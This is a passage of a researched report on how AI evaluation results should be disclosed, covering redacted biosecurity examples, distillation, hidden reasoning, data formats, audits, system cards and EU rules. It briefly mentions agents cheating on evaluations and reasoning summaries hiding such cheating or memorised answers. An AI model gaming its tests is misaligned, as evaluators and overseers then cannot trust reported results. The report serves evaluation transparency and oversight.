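The example can be heavily redacted. In a sample by McCaslin and colleagues, the question omits the pathogen's name and the property that the model should enhance, and the answer omits about 600 words of laboratory steps. Readers can still see that the task requires a detailed protocol and not just a fact, and a note places the question at the 54th percentile for difficulty.

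If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer can give it to an independent organisation, such as a government AI safety institute, which then provides a statement for the report, called an attestation. In a test of safeguards, for example, the organisation could confirm, without revealing the methods, that the developer tried hard to get round them. Readers learn that the organisation has checked, but they have to trust its competence and independence.

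Much of what developers leave out would be harmless to publish. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports predate STREAM, and none contained an example question, a full description of the elicitation or concrete conditions that would have overturned the conclusions.

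Anthropic's report, for instance, included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. Readers could not tell whether the questions tested recall of facts or the ability to plan. Publishing one redacted question could have made this clear, with far less risk of contamination than publishing the whole test.

The answer format can matter as much as the questions. On the Virology Capabilities Test, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% when they had to choose one correct answer. The test's creator, SecureBio, later required models to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI had disclosed its format, and SecureBio published its recommended method only afterwards. But explaining that the easier format might hide differences between strong models would not have helped anyone make a weapon, and it could have kept readers from concluding that o3 was no more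 capable than o1.

There is less agreement about elicitation. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* represents the preliminary views of an industry association of leading AI developers. It divides information into three levels:

- The public can see the research question, general methods, main findings, limitations and suitable example tasks.
- Trusted networks of governments, researchers and other developers can also see detailed threat scenarios, detailed methods and descriptions of how the evaluator enhanced the model.
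- Only those responsible for controlling the risk can see specific weaknesses of a model, training data and private test sets.

STREAM would make many elicitation details public, while the Frontier Model Forum places most of them at the middle level because they could help attackers. The Forum acknowledges that many experts disagree. Without those details, readers cannot tell whether a low score is due to weak elicitation. One compromise is to publish the hours spent on elicitation and the general methods, and show the exact prompts only to an independent reviewer.

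The result may also affect how much an evaluator can publish. The Forum reports that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, since outsiders need to check that claim and the outputs are less likely to be harmful. If the model does have the ability, researchers may publish little more than the level of risk. A sudden drop in detail could therefore suggest to readers that a model has become dangerous.

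STREAM covers only biology and chemistry benchmarks, though McCaslin and colleagues consider it fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity. Some cybersecurity outputs become less dangerous with time. A transcript that exploits an unknown software flaw could do great harm today but much less after most users have installed a patch. Delaying release therefore makes more sense for such a transcript than for a weapon recipe, because no patch can make the recipe less dangerous.

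STREAM covers only how well an evaluation is reported, not how good the evaluation is. A developer could describe a badly designed test in full and still meet every criterion, though readers would have a better chance of noticing the flaws.

### Commercial secrecy

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Companies use it to make smaller versions of their own models, but competitors can also use it to copy a model's abilities without permission. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* warns that the copy may not inherit the original's safety measures. Competitors particularly want the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering, because it shows another model how to reach an answer.

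Developers have reason to worry that competitors will use their models to train rival ones. According to Maldonado's *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation*, Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 that about 24,000 fraudulent accounts had held 16 million exchanges with Claude, probably to train a competing model. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that employees of the Chinese company DeepSeek had found ways round its access restrictions for the same purpose.

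Published benchmark results offer relatively few responses for training a rival model. OpenEval holds about 24,000 per model, whereas the accounts that Anthropic described obtained more than 600 times as many from Claude alone. Many benchmark responses are also just a letter or a short phrase, which would be of little use for training.

Agent transcripts, such as the HAL project's 2.5 billion tokens of model calls, are more valuable to distillers than a file of multiple-choice answers because they can show far more of how a model plans, uses tools and recovers from mistakes. The Frontier Model Forum lists coding and tool use among the abilities that distillers commonly target, so the commercial objection is stronger for these transcripts, especially if they include the full reasoning.

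Developers' terms of use often forbid training on their models' outputs. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that distillation by researchers is largely seen as legitimate if they are not trying to build a commercial competitor. An evaluator who publishes outputs for research may therefore have an acceptable purpose but no control over how others use them. A licence that bans training can deter honest companies, and gated access can record who downloads the data, but neither can stop someone willing to break the rules.

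### What a summary of the reasoning leaves out

Many developers protect their models by hiding the raw reasoning. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* quotes OpenAI's 2024 explanation, which mentions user experience, competitive advantage and the ability to monitor the reasoning. OpenAI also did not want users to see reasoning that it had not trained to follow its policies. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI advises developers not to show users the raw reasoning even of its open model, because that reasoning may contain harmful content or confidential instructions.

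Providers usually show a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* explains that, for Claude 4 models, a different model writes the summary, and customers who need the full text have to contact the sales team. AWS's *Extended thinking*, the guide for customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud service, adds that the summariser's instructions may change and that the number of tokens billed will not match the number in the visible text.

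Summaries make an evaluation harder to check. If a summary omits a mistake or a remembered answer, readers cannot tell whether the model never wrote it or the summariser left it out. Two summaries may also differ because the summariser's instructions changed between tests. Readers can still calculate cost from the billed token count, but they cannot see what the model used those tokens for.

OpenAI's contamination study shows what a summary of a model's reasoning can leave out. The researchers could see GPT-5.2 recalling the "edit_only" parameter because they had access to its reasoning. From a summary, they might have learned only that the model added a suitable parameter, which would have looked like good programming.

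Even an agent's full reasoning is an incomplete record of what it did, as AISI's cheating cases showed. Tool calls, results and final answers are often better evidence, and evaluators can publish those even if they withhold the reasoning.

Developers may one day alter a model's reasoning text instead of hiding it. Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues (2026) study ways to make this text less useful for training other models while keeping the model's own performance high. They warn that current methods can leave detectable changes, which reduce trust in the outputs. If a company adopted such a method, an evaluator could publish all the text it received and readers still would not know how closely it matched the model's original reasoning.

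Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, avoid most of these restrictions because evaluators can record the complete reasoning themselves. The programmer Armin Ronacher points out that the reasoning is just text the model produces before its final answer. It can be long and confusing, so evaluators should store it separately from the answer.

### Privacy and licensing

Some test items contain information about real people, such as medical notes or private messages. A model may repeat this information in its completion, so removing the original question is not enough. Agents that browse live websites can also pick up names, account details or other people's posts, which remain in the transcript.

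Evaluators can remove personal details before publication, but then readers no longer see the model's exact input, and the remaining clues may still identify someone. In such cases they may have to publish only scores and settings, or give vetted researchers access to the records. The OpenEval team stresses that signing up for access does not override privacy law or a licence. Burnell and colleagues accept privacy as a valid exception but argue that it should be rare, since psychology and medicine have made progress on sharing results despite much harder privacy problems.

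Licences can prevent release even when nobody's privacy is at risk. An evaluator may have permission to use exam questions in a test but not to republish them. Tests of whether models reproduce copyrighted books are especially hard to publish in full, because the completions that best demonstrate the problem contain the copied text. The evaluator could instead publish the length of each match and its location in the book, so that readers with a copy can find the passage.

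### The work of release and the fear of criticism

Evaluators already have the model's answers after running a test, so releasing them requires no new queries. But evaluators do have to convert the files to a usable format, check them for errors and sensitive content, document them and upload them. Burnell and colleagues note that researchers have had little incentive to do this work or to maintain the files afterwards.

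Shared software can do much of the work of converting data to a standard format, and a common archive can spare other research groups from assembling the same data. But software can't reliably detect dangerous laboratory steps or patients' names in transcripts, so people have to check for them. That takes little work for a standard multiple-choice test and much more for thousands of agent runs on the open web. Someone also has to pay for storage and corrections for as long as the archive exists.

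Researchers may also hesitate for personal reasons. Burnell and colleagues report that many fear others will find flaws in their systems or scoop them by using the data to publish a discovery first. A team that has spent a year collecting results has a fair claim to analyse them first. A short embargo can protect that claim, and a citable identifier for the dataset can give the team credit when others use it. Journals, conferences and funders can also make release a condition of publication or funding, so that the burden does not fall only on careful researchers.

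Fear of being shown wrong is understandable, but it is a poor reason to withhold results that other people rely on. Anthropic corrected its BrowseComp scores by a quarter of a point, and OpenAI publicly withdrew its advice about SWE-bench Pro. Both found the problems themselves and could explain them in their own words, whereas a junior researcher whose main result is overturned by someone else's analysis may lose far more. Credit for releasing data would help most if researchers received it even when their original conclusions turned out to be wrong.

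### How much each kind of evaluation can disclose

The recommendations below follow from these objections and replies. The row on biology and chemistry draws on STREAM. An evaluation that fits several rows needs the restrictions from each.

| Kind of evaluation | Fullest reasonable disclosure | What to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark, open-weight model | Configuration, prompts, completions, full reasoning and item scores | Nothing, unless a licence or privacy law requires it |
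| Public benchmark, commercial model with hidden reasoning | The same, with a labelled summary and token counts in place of the full reasoning | The full reasoning, which an independent reviewer could inspect |
| Secret test still in use | Configuration, one example item, and item scores under coded identifiers | Other items, prompts and completions, until the evaluator retires the test |
| Agent test on the open web | Configuration, scores, and transcripts in encrypted or gated files | Answers in plain text while the test is in use, and personal data permanently |
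| Dangerous biology or chemistry | Methods, scores, uncertainty, human comparison and a redacted example | Hazardous questions and answers, with an attestation from an independent organisation |
| Dangerous cyber abilities | Configuration, success rates, costs and transcripts without usable attack details | Details of unfixed flaws until users have had time to install a correction, and reusable attack methods for longer |
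| Private or licensed material | Configuration, scores and whatever text the law and the licence allow | The remaining text, with access for vetted researchers where permitted |

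## In what form should results be published, and who keeps them available?

After deciding what to release, evaluators have to choose a file format and a place to keep the files. Their choices differ, so outsiders often struggle to use even complete outputs. Batzner and colleagues found 31 reporting formats when they gathered public results for the Every Eval Ever repository.

HELM spreads one run over up to five files, with the prompts and completions in one, the item scores in another and the settings in a third. EleutherAI's lm-eval writes a results file and saves the individual answers only if the evaluator turns this on. Inspect, the UK AISI's harness, keeps everything in a single log. Software written for one of these formats can't read the other two. Many results appear only in papers or on leaderboards, without any log.

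Model names are also inconsistent and imprecise. The repository has 610 results for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and 604 for "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", which a program would treat as two models. Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, and neither name shows which one was tested.

### The Every Eval Ever record

The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions, launched Every Eval Ever in February 2026. About 40 researchers gave structured feedback on the schema and about 110 commented informally. Each record is a text file with named fields that software can read, and it describes one evaluation run of one model. It has five blocks:

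- **Source.** The contributor states who produced the result and whether that was the model's developer, an independent party or the contributor. Another field shows whether the score comes from a document, such as a paper, or directly from a run. The harness and its version have a field of their own.
- **Model and access.** This block gives the model's name and developer. It also names the online service that ran the model, or the inference engine if the evaluator ran it locally.
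- **Generation settings.** These include the temperature, the maximum length and, for agents, the tools and limits.
- **Results and their meaning.** Each score comes with its metric, its range, its uncertainty if known, and whether higher or lower is better. For ratings such as low, medium and high, the contributor enters numbers and records what each one means.
- **Item-level data.** An optional second file has one line per item, with the prompt, the correct answer, the completion, the method of extracting the answer and the score. For agents, it contains the messages and tool calls. It can also include token counts, response times and error messages.

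The two conflicting MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B show how this works. Suppose a contributor enters both from Hugging Face's account of the dispute and has no logs:

| Field | First record | Second record |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A random code | A different random code |
| Source | Document from Hugging Face, an independent party | The same |
| Harness | HELM | lm-eval, January 2023 version |
| Model | LLaMA 65B, Meta | The same |
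| Access | Unknown | Unknown |
| Generation settings | Unknown | None, because the harness compared probabilities and generated no text |
| Result | MMLU accuracy 0.637, range 0 to 1, higher is better | MMLU accuracy 0.488, range 0 to 1, higher is better |
| Item-level file | None | None |

Readers can see from the harness field that the scores may not be comparable. To understand why the scores differ, they would also need to know how each harness built its prompts and parsed the answers. The contributor could explain this in a field for additional details, but the schema does not ensure that they will.

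### What the design gives up

The most important design choice is to make generation settings and item-level data optional, so the repository can include older results that a stricter standard would exclude. But this means a record can pass every check and still lack the information a reader needs. The table shows how often results include each kind of information, averaged with equal weight for each of the 31 formats.

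| Information | Share of results |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Link to the source or dataset | 96% |
| Metric identifier | 77% |
| Online service that ran the model | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Maximum length | 23% |
| Number of model parameters | 3% |

If every result counts equally instead, only about 2% name the service, because the largest sources rarely do. This figure measures how complete the repository is, although IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* presents it as how often model providers named the service. Most of the records come from papers and leaderboards, and some original evaluators may have disclosed details that nobody copied into the repository. Requiring results to name the service would have excluded nearly everything collected so far.

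The second major choice is to keep contradictory results side by side. Every run gets its own random identifier, because matching on a fixed list of settings doesn't guarantee that two runs were identical. Both LLaMA scores therefore stay in the repository. The maintainers don't decide which is correct, so a reader who wants one number has to choose.

Readers also have to remove duplicates themselves. The validator warns about records with the same model, benchmark, metric and evaluator but does not reject them. A comment in the EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary* notes that collecting the same result again later could create a redundant copy. Anyone who averages the records without removing duplicates will count some results twice.

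The maintainers do not edit or delete accepted records, since that could invalidate analyses that rely on them. Under the proposed rules, a correction is a new record linked to the old one, and a retracted record stays in place with a note explaining why it was retracted. Nobody had disputed a record when Batzner and colleagues described these rules, so the procedure was still untested. Its main weakness is that someone who downloads only the scores may miss the note.

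New versions of the schema can add fields, such as ones for agents, without changing older records. Those records stay valid, but a search that uses a new field will miss them.

### Converters and validation

Few evaluators would retype their logs, so the project provides converters for three harnesses.

| Harness | What the converter reads | Where information can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| HELM | Four required files and an optional fifth with the overall statistics | Without the fifth file, the record may have no overall score |
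| lm-eval | The results file and, if available, the individual answers | The converter has to work out the model's name from a line of settings |
| Inspect | The complete log, including any model used as a judge and its instructions | Names differ between services, so the converter has to standardise them |

A converter can also introduce errors. If an lm-eval answer has no numerical score, the converter scores it 0 and marks it incorrect. A reader could then mistake a missing score for a wrong answer. Evaluators should therefore keep the original logs and publish them with the converted record.

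Contributors have written converters for 15 other sources, including the leaderboards of AlpacaEval, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0. These converters usually capture only what the leaderboard shows, such as a score and sometimes a cost.

The validator then checks that the required fields are present, that each contains the right type of data and that the record is consistent. Contributors can run it on their own computers, and an automated program can run it again when they submit. The validator can detect a missing model name but not a false score.

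### How large is the collection, and what is it worth?

In May 2026, the repository held about 230,000 results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. IBM Research notes that many of the benchmarks are variations on popular ones. About 71% of the results came through alphaXiv, a website built around research papers, and 12% came from Hugging Face. The collection's size therefore mostly reflects how well the project gathers existing results, not how many developers have adopted its format.

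Batzner and colleagues estimated what it would cost to produce these results again. They assumed that each result needs a run of 1,000 items, with 100 tokens of input and 20 of output per item. They then added 60% for a language model that judges the answers. At $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, one run costs

160,000 × $3/1,000,000 + 32,000 × $15/1,000,000 = $0.96.

For 230,000 runs, the total is about $221,000. Estimates with other prices range from about $4,000, without a judge, to $368,000.

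These figures are probably too low for current models, which write much longer answers. If each answer took about 290 tokens, as Qwen3-8B's did on GSM8K, the middle estimate would rise to about $1.07 million even without a judge. But one run can produce several results, so fewer than 230,000 runs may be needed. The savings also depend on the research question, because a stored score can replace a new run in a study of average scores but not in a study of the mistakes behind them.

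### Other formats

OpenEval organises its data by item instead of by run. Each entry contains one question and every tested model's responses to it. In an example from WildBench, a test based on real user requests, the entry includes the conversation, the reply from Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the temperature and the length limit. It also records the judge, GPT-4o, and the questions it used to grade the reply.

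OpenEval's structure makes it easy to see which models failed a particular question. With Every Eval Ever, a researcher would have to collect the answers from many separate files. But OpenEval cannot store a score from a paper that did not publish individual answers, which excludes most of what Every Eval Ever contains. The two projects are working together to share results.

Neither format gives much space to what a test is for or where it falls short. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) proposes a written template for this, with 27 questions about who made the test, what it measures, how its data are organised, how it is scored and how reliable it is. The paper's factsheet for HumanEval, a programming test, lists three limitations: it covers only Python, its test cases are public, and changing the prompt's format can shift scores by 10%.

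One factsheet can serve every report that uses the same benchmark. It describes the evaluation method but does not store each model's scores or answers. Much of it is free text, so software cannot easily compare two factsheets, and readers depend on the benchmark's creators to be frank about its weaknesses.

Hugging Face's Community Evals, also launched in February 2026, shows scores on model pages, where people choose models. Anyone can propose a score for a model, and the site adds it to the benchmark's leaderboard. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) emphasises that the site keeps a history of every change.

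Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* describes a format that requires only the dataset, the task and the score. Its examples include a score of 20.90 on one test and 0.412 on another, presumably a percentage and a proportion, but the format has no field for the scale. Contributors can also add a date, notes and a link to the full outputs.

Community Evals also gives model developers more control over unfavourable results. A developer can remove a disputed score by closing the proposal, and a benchmark's maintainers can hide a model from the leaderboard. These controls help remove mistakes and spam, but a developer could also close a proposal to suppress an accurate low score. In Every Eval Ever, the same score would stay in the repository.

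| Format | Unit of record | Best suited to | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every Eval Ever | One run of one model | Comparing scores and settings from many sources | Settings and answers are often missing |
| OpenEval | One item with all its responses | Studying questions and mistakes | Cannot include scores without individual answers |
| Eval Factsheets | One evaluation method | Explaining what a test measures and its limits | Contains no model-by-model results or answers |
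| Community Evals | One score on a model's page | Showing results to people choosing a model | Requires no settings, and developers can remove scores |

These formats work better together. The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* describes a tool that copies a score to the model's Hugging Face page and links it to the full record. The tool supports only four benchmarks (MMLU-Pro, GPQA, HLE and GSM8K) and skips models without a Hugging Face page, including many commercial ones. If the page already shows a different score for the same benchmark, the tool reports a conflict for a person to review.

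Hugging Face and the EvalEval Coalition use "verified" differently. On Hugging Face, it means that the evaluation ran on the company's own service with Inspect. The Coalition's *Get a verified checkmark* explains that its mark is for results that came through the submitting organisation's official account, which confirms who submitted the score but not how they obtained it.

### HELM after June 2026

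A well-designed format is of little use if the files disappear. HELM was unusually open from the start and published the requests and responses behind all its leaderboards. Readers can browse individual prompts and answers on its website or download the raw files without an account.

HELM's raw result files are very large. *Downloading Raw Results*, from Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind HELM, lists 13 collections. Most take up a few hundred gigabytes, but the original, now called Classic, takes up more than five terabytes. Someone outside the project wrote a tool to make downloading easier. The tool's entry on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, gives a count of 8,526 runs for an early release of HELM.

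On June 1, 2026, HELM entered maintenance mode. Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* sets out what this means:

- The code and leaderboards stay online, and volunteers maintain them as their time allows.
- The leaderboards will not include any new evaluations.
- Volunteers may still accept code for notable new models and scenarios, as well as important repairs, but no new features.
- The maintainers can no longer actively support research collaborations.

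People can therefore still run HELM on a new model, but they have to publish the result elsewhere. The leaderboards will gradually become a historical record, because a buyer in 2027 will not find that year's models on them.

According to the policy, some tests may stop working when companies change their online services or withdraw models. Stanford CRFM's *Reproducing Leaderboards* uses a June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo as its example. Once a company withdraws a model, nobody outside the company can repeat the run or try the model on a new question, so the saved answers may be the best public evidence of how it behaved.

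Withdrawing one model can also affect tests of others. If a benchmark uses a commercial model as its judge, evaluators can't score new answers in the same way once that model is withdrawn. They can switch to another judge, but to keep old and new scores comparable, they need the old models' saved answers so that the new judge can score those too.

Copies in other archives provide some protection against loss. Every Eval Ever includes about 4,700 results from Stanford CRFM, and OpenEval has converted some of HELM's individual answers. But neither is a full backup of the original files. Batzner and colleagues needed HELM's detailed logs to explain the empty Pythia completions.

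### Who pays for shared records?

Batzner and colleagues call shared evaluation records a public good, because everyone needs them but no single organisation has enough reason to pay for them. A company that publishes its outputs bears the cost, while competitors and critics get much of the benefit.

Storage is probably one of the smaller expenses. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, storing the roughly five terabytes of HELM Classic would cost about $100 a month. Downloads can cost more, since a host that pays ten cents per gigabyte would spend about $500 on each full copy. The largest expense is likely to be people's time, because someone has to answer questions, correct errors and update the software when a harness or online service changes.

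The current projects cover these costs in different ways. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, funded the work on OpenEval. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* acknowledges that the repository will need continued funding and suggests sharing the work among several institutions under common rules. Every Eval Ever relies on volunteers and rewards major contributors with co-authorship of its papers. Co-authorship attracts people to a new project, but it may not persuade them to spend years correcting old records.

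Hugging Face hosts both the Every Eval Ever repository and Community Evals. This saves the projects money but makes them dependent on one company, which has a commercial interest in how people choose models. Keeping a second copy of the results at a university or public archive would reduce that dependence. Funders could also require evaluators to budget for storage and maintenance, since a grant that pays only for the original runs leaves nobody responsible for the files afterwards.

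### Will enough people use the same standard?

A new standard can make fragmentation worse if few people adopt it, because researchers then have one more format to support. Every Eval Ever reduces this risk by converting existing formats, so evaluators can keep using their current harness. The project's maintainers then have to update a converter whenever its source format changes.

There are some early signs of wider use. The link with Community Evals benefits contributors by making their scores visible on model pages. Developers of the website software Drupal have proposed building their own result format on the Every Eval Ever schema. However, the coalition is still calling on model developers to submit results, and IBM Research, whose staff helped create the schema, says its usefulness will depend on broader adoption.

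The best measure of adoption would be how many evaluators submit complete records of their own runs, including settings and individual answers. A large number of scores copied from papers shows that a common format is possible, but copying scores does not require evaluators to change how they report results.

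## How much is disclosed today, and who requires it?

Most public evaluation results still omit the settings used to produce them, and the main laws on advanced AI do not require developers to publish their models' full answers. The largest survey of current practice, the Evaluation Cards audit (Reuel et al., June 2026), examined public results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks.

### The Evaluation Cards audit

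To decide what a good report should contain, the team searched 748 papers on evaluation practice, kept 52 and extracted 730 recommendations. It also interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists. It then built a website that combines three kinds of data. Scores and settings come from the Every Eval Ever repository. Descriptions of benchmarks come from Auto-BenchmarkCards, a tool that uses a language model to summarise catalogues, code repositories and papers. Public catalogues supply model details such as release dates and sizes.

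The collection held 101,955 results from 30 organisations. A benchmark's name often does not specify which part of it someone ran. For example, GPT-5's score of 0.994 on MATH is its accuracy on the advanced mathematics part of MATH-500, as reported by Artificial Analysis, which ranks models. The team therefore counted each combination of model, benchmark and exact metric separately, and found 50,461.

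The website attaches four signals to these results:

| Signal | Question | What the software checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Could someone else repeat the run? | Whether the record gives the temperature and maximum length and, for agents, the harness, plan and limits | Ignores random seeds and hardware |
| Completeness | Is there enough documentation to interpret the score? | How many of 28 fields contain information | Counts fields without judging their quality |
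| Provenance | Who reported the score, and what risks does the benchmark carry? | Whether the reporter is the developer or an outsider, and any known risks | Relies on contributors to describe their own relationship with the developer |
| Comparability | Do different reports agree? | Whether scores differ by more than 5%, and which settings differ | Ignores chance |

The website shows what is missing, in plain language for policymakers and field by field for researchers, but does not give grades or pass marks.

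Of the 50,461 combinations, 48,698 (96.5%) lacked at least one of the basic fields for reproducibility. The maximum length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. At least 93% must therefore have lacked both:

95.6% + 93.9% − 96.5% = 93.0%.

For agent benchmarks, every combination lacked the evaluation plan and the limits on the run.

For the 180 model-benchmark pairs that both developers and third parties had reported, developers filled in 0.0% of the basic fields and third parties filled in 16.6%.

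Benchmark documentation was also thin. The median benchmark had 10.7% of its fields filled, or about three of 28. Every record included a score, but few described the test's purpose or limitations.

### Two figures for disagreement

Only 1.8% of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, or about 900, had scores from more than one reporter. Reuel and colleagues give two very different figures for how often those reporters' scores differed by more than 5%.

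| What the team counted | Total | Disagreements above 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of model and benchmark with more than one reporter | About 900 | 7.2%, or about 65 |
| Groups of results on the same metric from more than one organisation | 181 | 51.9%, or 94 |

The percentages probably describe many of the same disagreements but have different denominators. Two organisations can both test a model on a benchmark without reporting the same metric for the same part of it. Such a pair is among the 900 but has no scores to compare, so it lowers the first percentage. The 181 groups contain only comparable results. One pair can also include several metrics, which would explain how about 65 pairs could produce 94 disagreements.

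The 51.9% is therefore more relevant to a reader who finds two organisations' scores on the same metric. It does not mean that half of all published scores are wrong. Organisations may be more likely to retest a model when they doubt an earlier result, which would make disagreements more common in this group. Score differences on small tests can also exceed the threshold by chance. On a test with 30 problems, two extra correct answers raise the score by 6.7 percentage points.

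Developers' unchecked claims account for a minority of the 98.2% of pairs with a single reporter. Results that came only from the developer made up 15.1% for agent benchmarks, 12.5% for general benchmarks and 0.8% for safety benchmarks. Most of the other single-reporter results presumably came from leaderboards and other outsiders, and nobody had repeated those tests.

### Missing from the database or from the source?

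The audit measures what reached a database, which may be less than what the evaluators disclosed. A developer may give the temperature in a paper's appendix, but a program that copies only the table of scores will leave that field empty. Agent benchmarks are probably affected, because the agent fields are empty in every record, yet some of the papers Moghadasi and Ghaderi read described their scaffolds and environments at least in part.

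This problem may also explain some of the gap between developers and outside evaluators. Developers tend to publish scores in papers and announcements, while outside evaluators are more likely to submit harness logs, which record many settings automatically. The 180 pairs are also less than half a percent of the total. The 0.0% figure therefore does not show that developers never state their settings.

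Someone could estimate how much the audit overstates the problem by checking a random sample of the incomplete records against their original sources. If the sources included the temperature for 30 of 100 records that lacked it, the share of results without a disclosed temperature would fall from 93.9% to about 66%. The sources would have to include nearly half of the missing temperatures before most results could count as disclosed.

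Several other details make the figures look worse than actual practice:

- Some tests have no temperature to report, because the model generates no text.
- Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description from Auto-BenchmarkCards. The median benchmark therefore had none, which helps explain why only about three of its 28 fields contained information.
- One field, for whether a model or benchmark is still maintained, was new, and contributors had to fill it in voluntarily. That nobody had done so says little about how they normally report results.

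The audit's reproducibility check is lenient. For an ordinary question-and-answer test, a record can pass with only a temperature and a maximum length, even if nobody has published the prompts.

Reuel and colleagues invite evaluators to add missing details of their runs on the Evaluation Cards website and to suggest documentation that the collection lacks. Until evaluators do so, anyone who uses software to compare thousands of results has to work without those details, even when some of them appear in an appendix.

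### Forty reports read in full

Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined 40 complete technical reports on open-weight models, which avoids the problem of incomplete copying. The reports were randomly sampled, balanced by year, from 64 eligible reports linked in the documentation of Hugging Face's main software library for language models.

| Practice | Reports out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Tested the rival models again under one setup | 8 |
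| Took some or all of the rivals' scores from other reports | 22 |
| Included an evaluation by a third party | 8 |
| Stated more than one training run, or the variation between runs | 4 |
| Gave the mix of training data, the number of training tokens and the computing power together | 1 |

More than half of the reports compared the new model with scores copied from someone else's tests, which may have used different prompts or settings. Copying can be unavoidable, for instance when the developer cannot run the other model. Türkoğlu asks developers to mark copied scores so that readers know which differences could come from the tests instead of the models.

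Two reports show that better practice is possible. The Mistral 7B report evaluated all the comparison models with its own software, and the OLMoE report ran every evaluation itself with five solved examples. Neither gives the number of training runs behind its results.

The figure for repeated runs refers to training, not testing. None of the 26 reports from 2024 onward stated more than one training run, which is understandable because training a large model twice can double the budget. Disclosing that the results come from a single run would take only one sentence.

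Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, coded each report separately, and a third, Grok 4.7, settled their disagreements. The first two agreed well on most of the practices in the table, with chance-corrected agreement scores of 0.73 to 0.88 out of 1. They agreed much less (0.30) on whether a report described its training data in enough detail for someone to rebuild the mix.

Each coder had to supply a quotation, and a program checked that it appeared in the report. This catches invented quotations but not misread ones, and no person has checked the coding. If the program could not find a quotation, it gave the report the lowest value, so the study may undercount good practice. But the study also left out 80 of the library's 171 model designs because they had no linked paper, which probably makes disclosure look better than it is.

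The study did not record temperatures, prompts or item-level data, so it cannot confirm the 96.5% figure. It does show that even readers with the whole report often cannot verify the test conditions behind its comparisons.

### What readers can learn from system cards

Developers of the leading commercial models publish many of their test results in system cards, which accompany a new model and describe its abilities and risks. Reed and colleagues found that three system cards from 2025 left out important information about their biology and chemistry tests.

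In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) reports that researchers at AI companies read competitors' system cards to learn how those companies handle practical problems such as alignment training and monitoring, but that the cards rarely give enough detail to be as useful as they could be. Cotra works with METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, and often talks to these researchers. This evidence is informal, but the researchers know the subject well and have a practical reason to look for the details.

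A system card would need four kinds of information for outsiders to check a benchmark score:

| Information | What the card should make clear | What a reader could miss without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The exact wording, including any general instructions | Wording that suits one model better than another |
| Settings | The model version, reasoning effort, limits and tools | A score that required far more computation than a rival's |
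| Attempts | The number planned, completed and left out, with reasons | A favourable selection of runs |
| Transcripts | Some or all of the outputs, and how the developer selected them | Cheating, grading errors and broken environments |

The third row matters because developers often finish system cards under time pressure. The essay *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* describes a hypothetical company that planned ten trials but lost three to technical faults. Everyone else is ready to launch, so the company reports results over five trials instead of rerunning the test.

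If the model succeeded in four of the seven valid trials, its success rate would be 57%. By choosing which five to report, the company could publish a rate as low as 40% or as high as 80%. This could happen without any intent to deceive, since staff may sincerely believe that the runs they leave out were faulty. Readers could tell that runs were missing if they knew how many were planned and completed, and they could use the transcripts to judge whether the exclusions were fair.

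The essay proposes that independent organisations run the evaluations in system cards, using a standard method. Developers would no longer choose which runs to report, and models from different companies would be easier to compare. Developers could still publish their own best-effort scores alongside the independent ones.

One document also has to serve very different readers. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) point out in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* that benchmark scores may help researchers and customers but are unlikely to mean much to investors or policymakers. They recommend standard topics and formats, so that readers can compare companies and follow each one over time. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which has drafted similar disclosure recommendations and is a client of Allison-Hope's. Their advice is about company reporting in general, but it also applies to system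 cards. A short summary can serve most readers, with links to the configuration and item-level data for the few who want to check it.

### What laws require

The European Union's AI Act rules for general-purpose models, which people can use for many different tasks, began to apply on August 2, 2025. Article 53 requires developers to keep technical documentation of each model, including "the results of its evaluation", and to give it to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request. The public receives a summary of the training content, not the evaluation results.

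Article 55 adds duties for the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk. Their developers must evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The Act does not name a harness or benchmark, so two developers can comply and produce scores that aren't comparable.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on July 10, 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers models with systemic risk. Companies that sign it send the AI Office a report on each such model, describing how they ran and scored the relevant evaluations and how they elicited the model's abilities. The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more.

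Random samples are more informative than examples that the developer picks, but five are too few to detect rare problems. If 5% of a model's runs involved cheating, a random sample of five would include at least one such run only 23% of the time:

1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.23.

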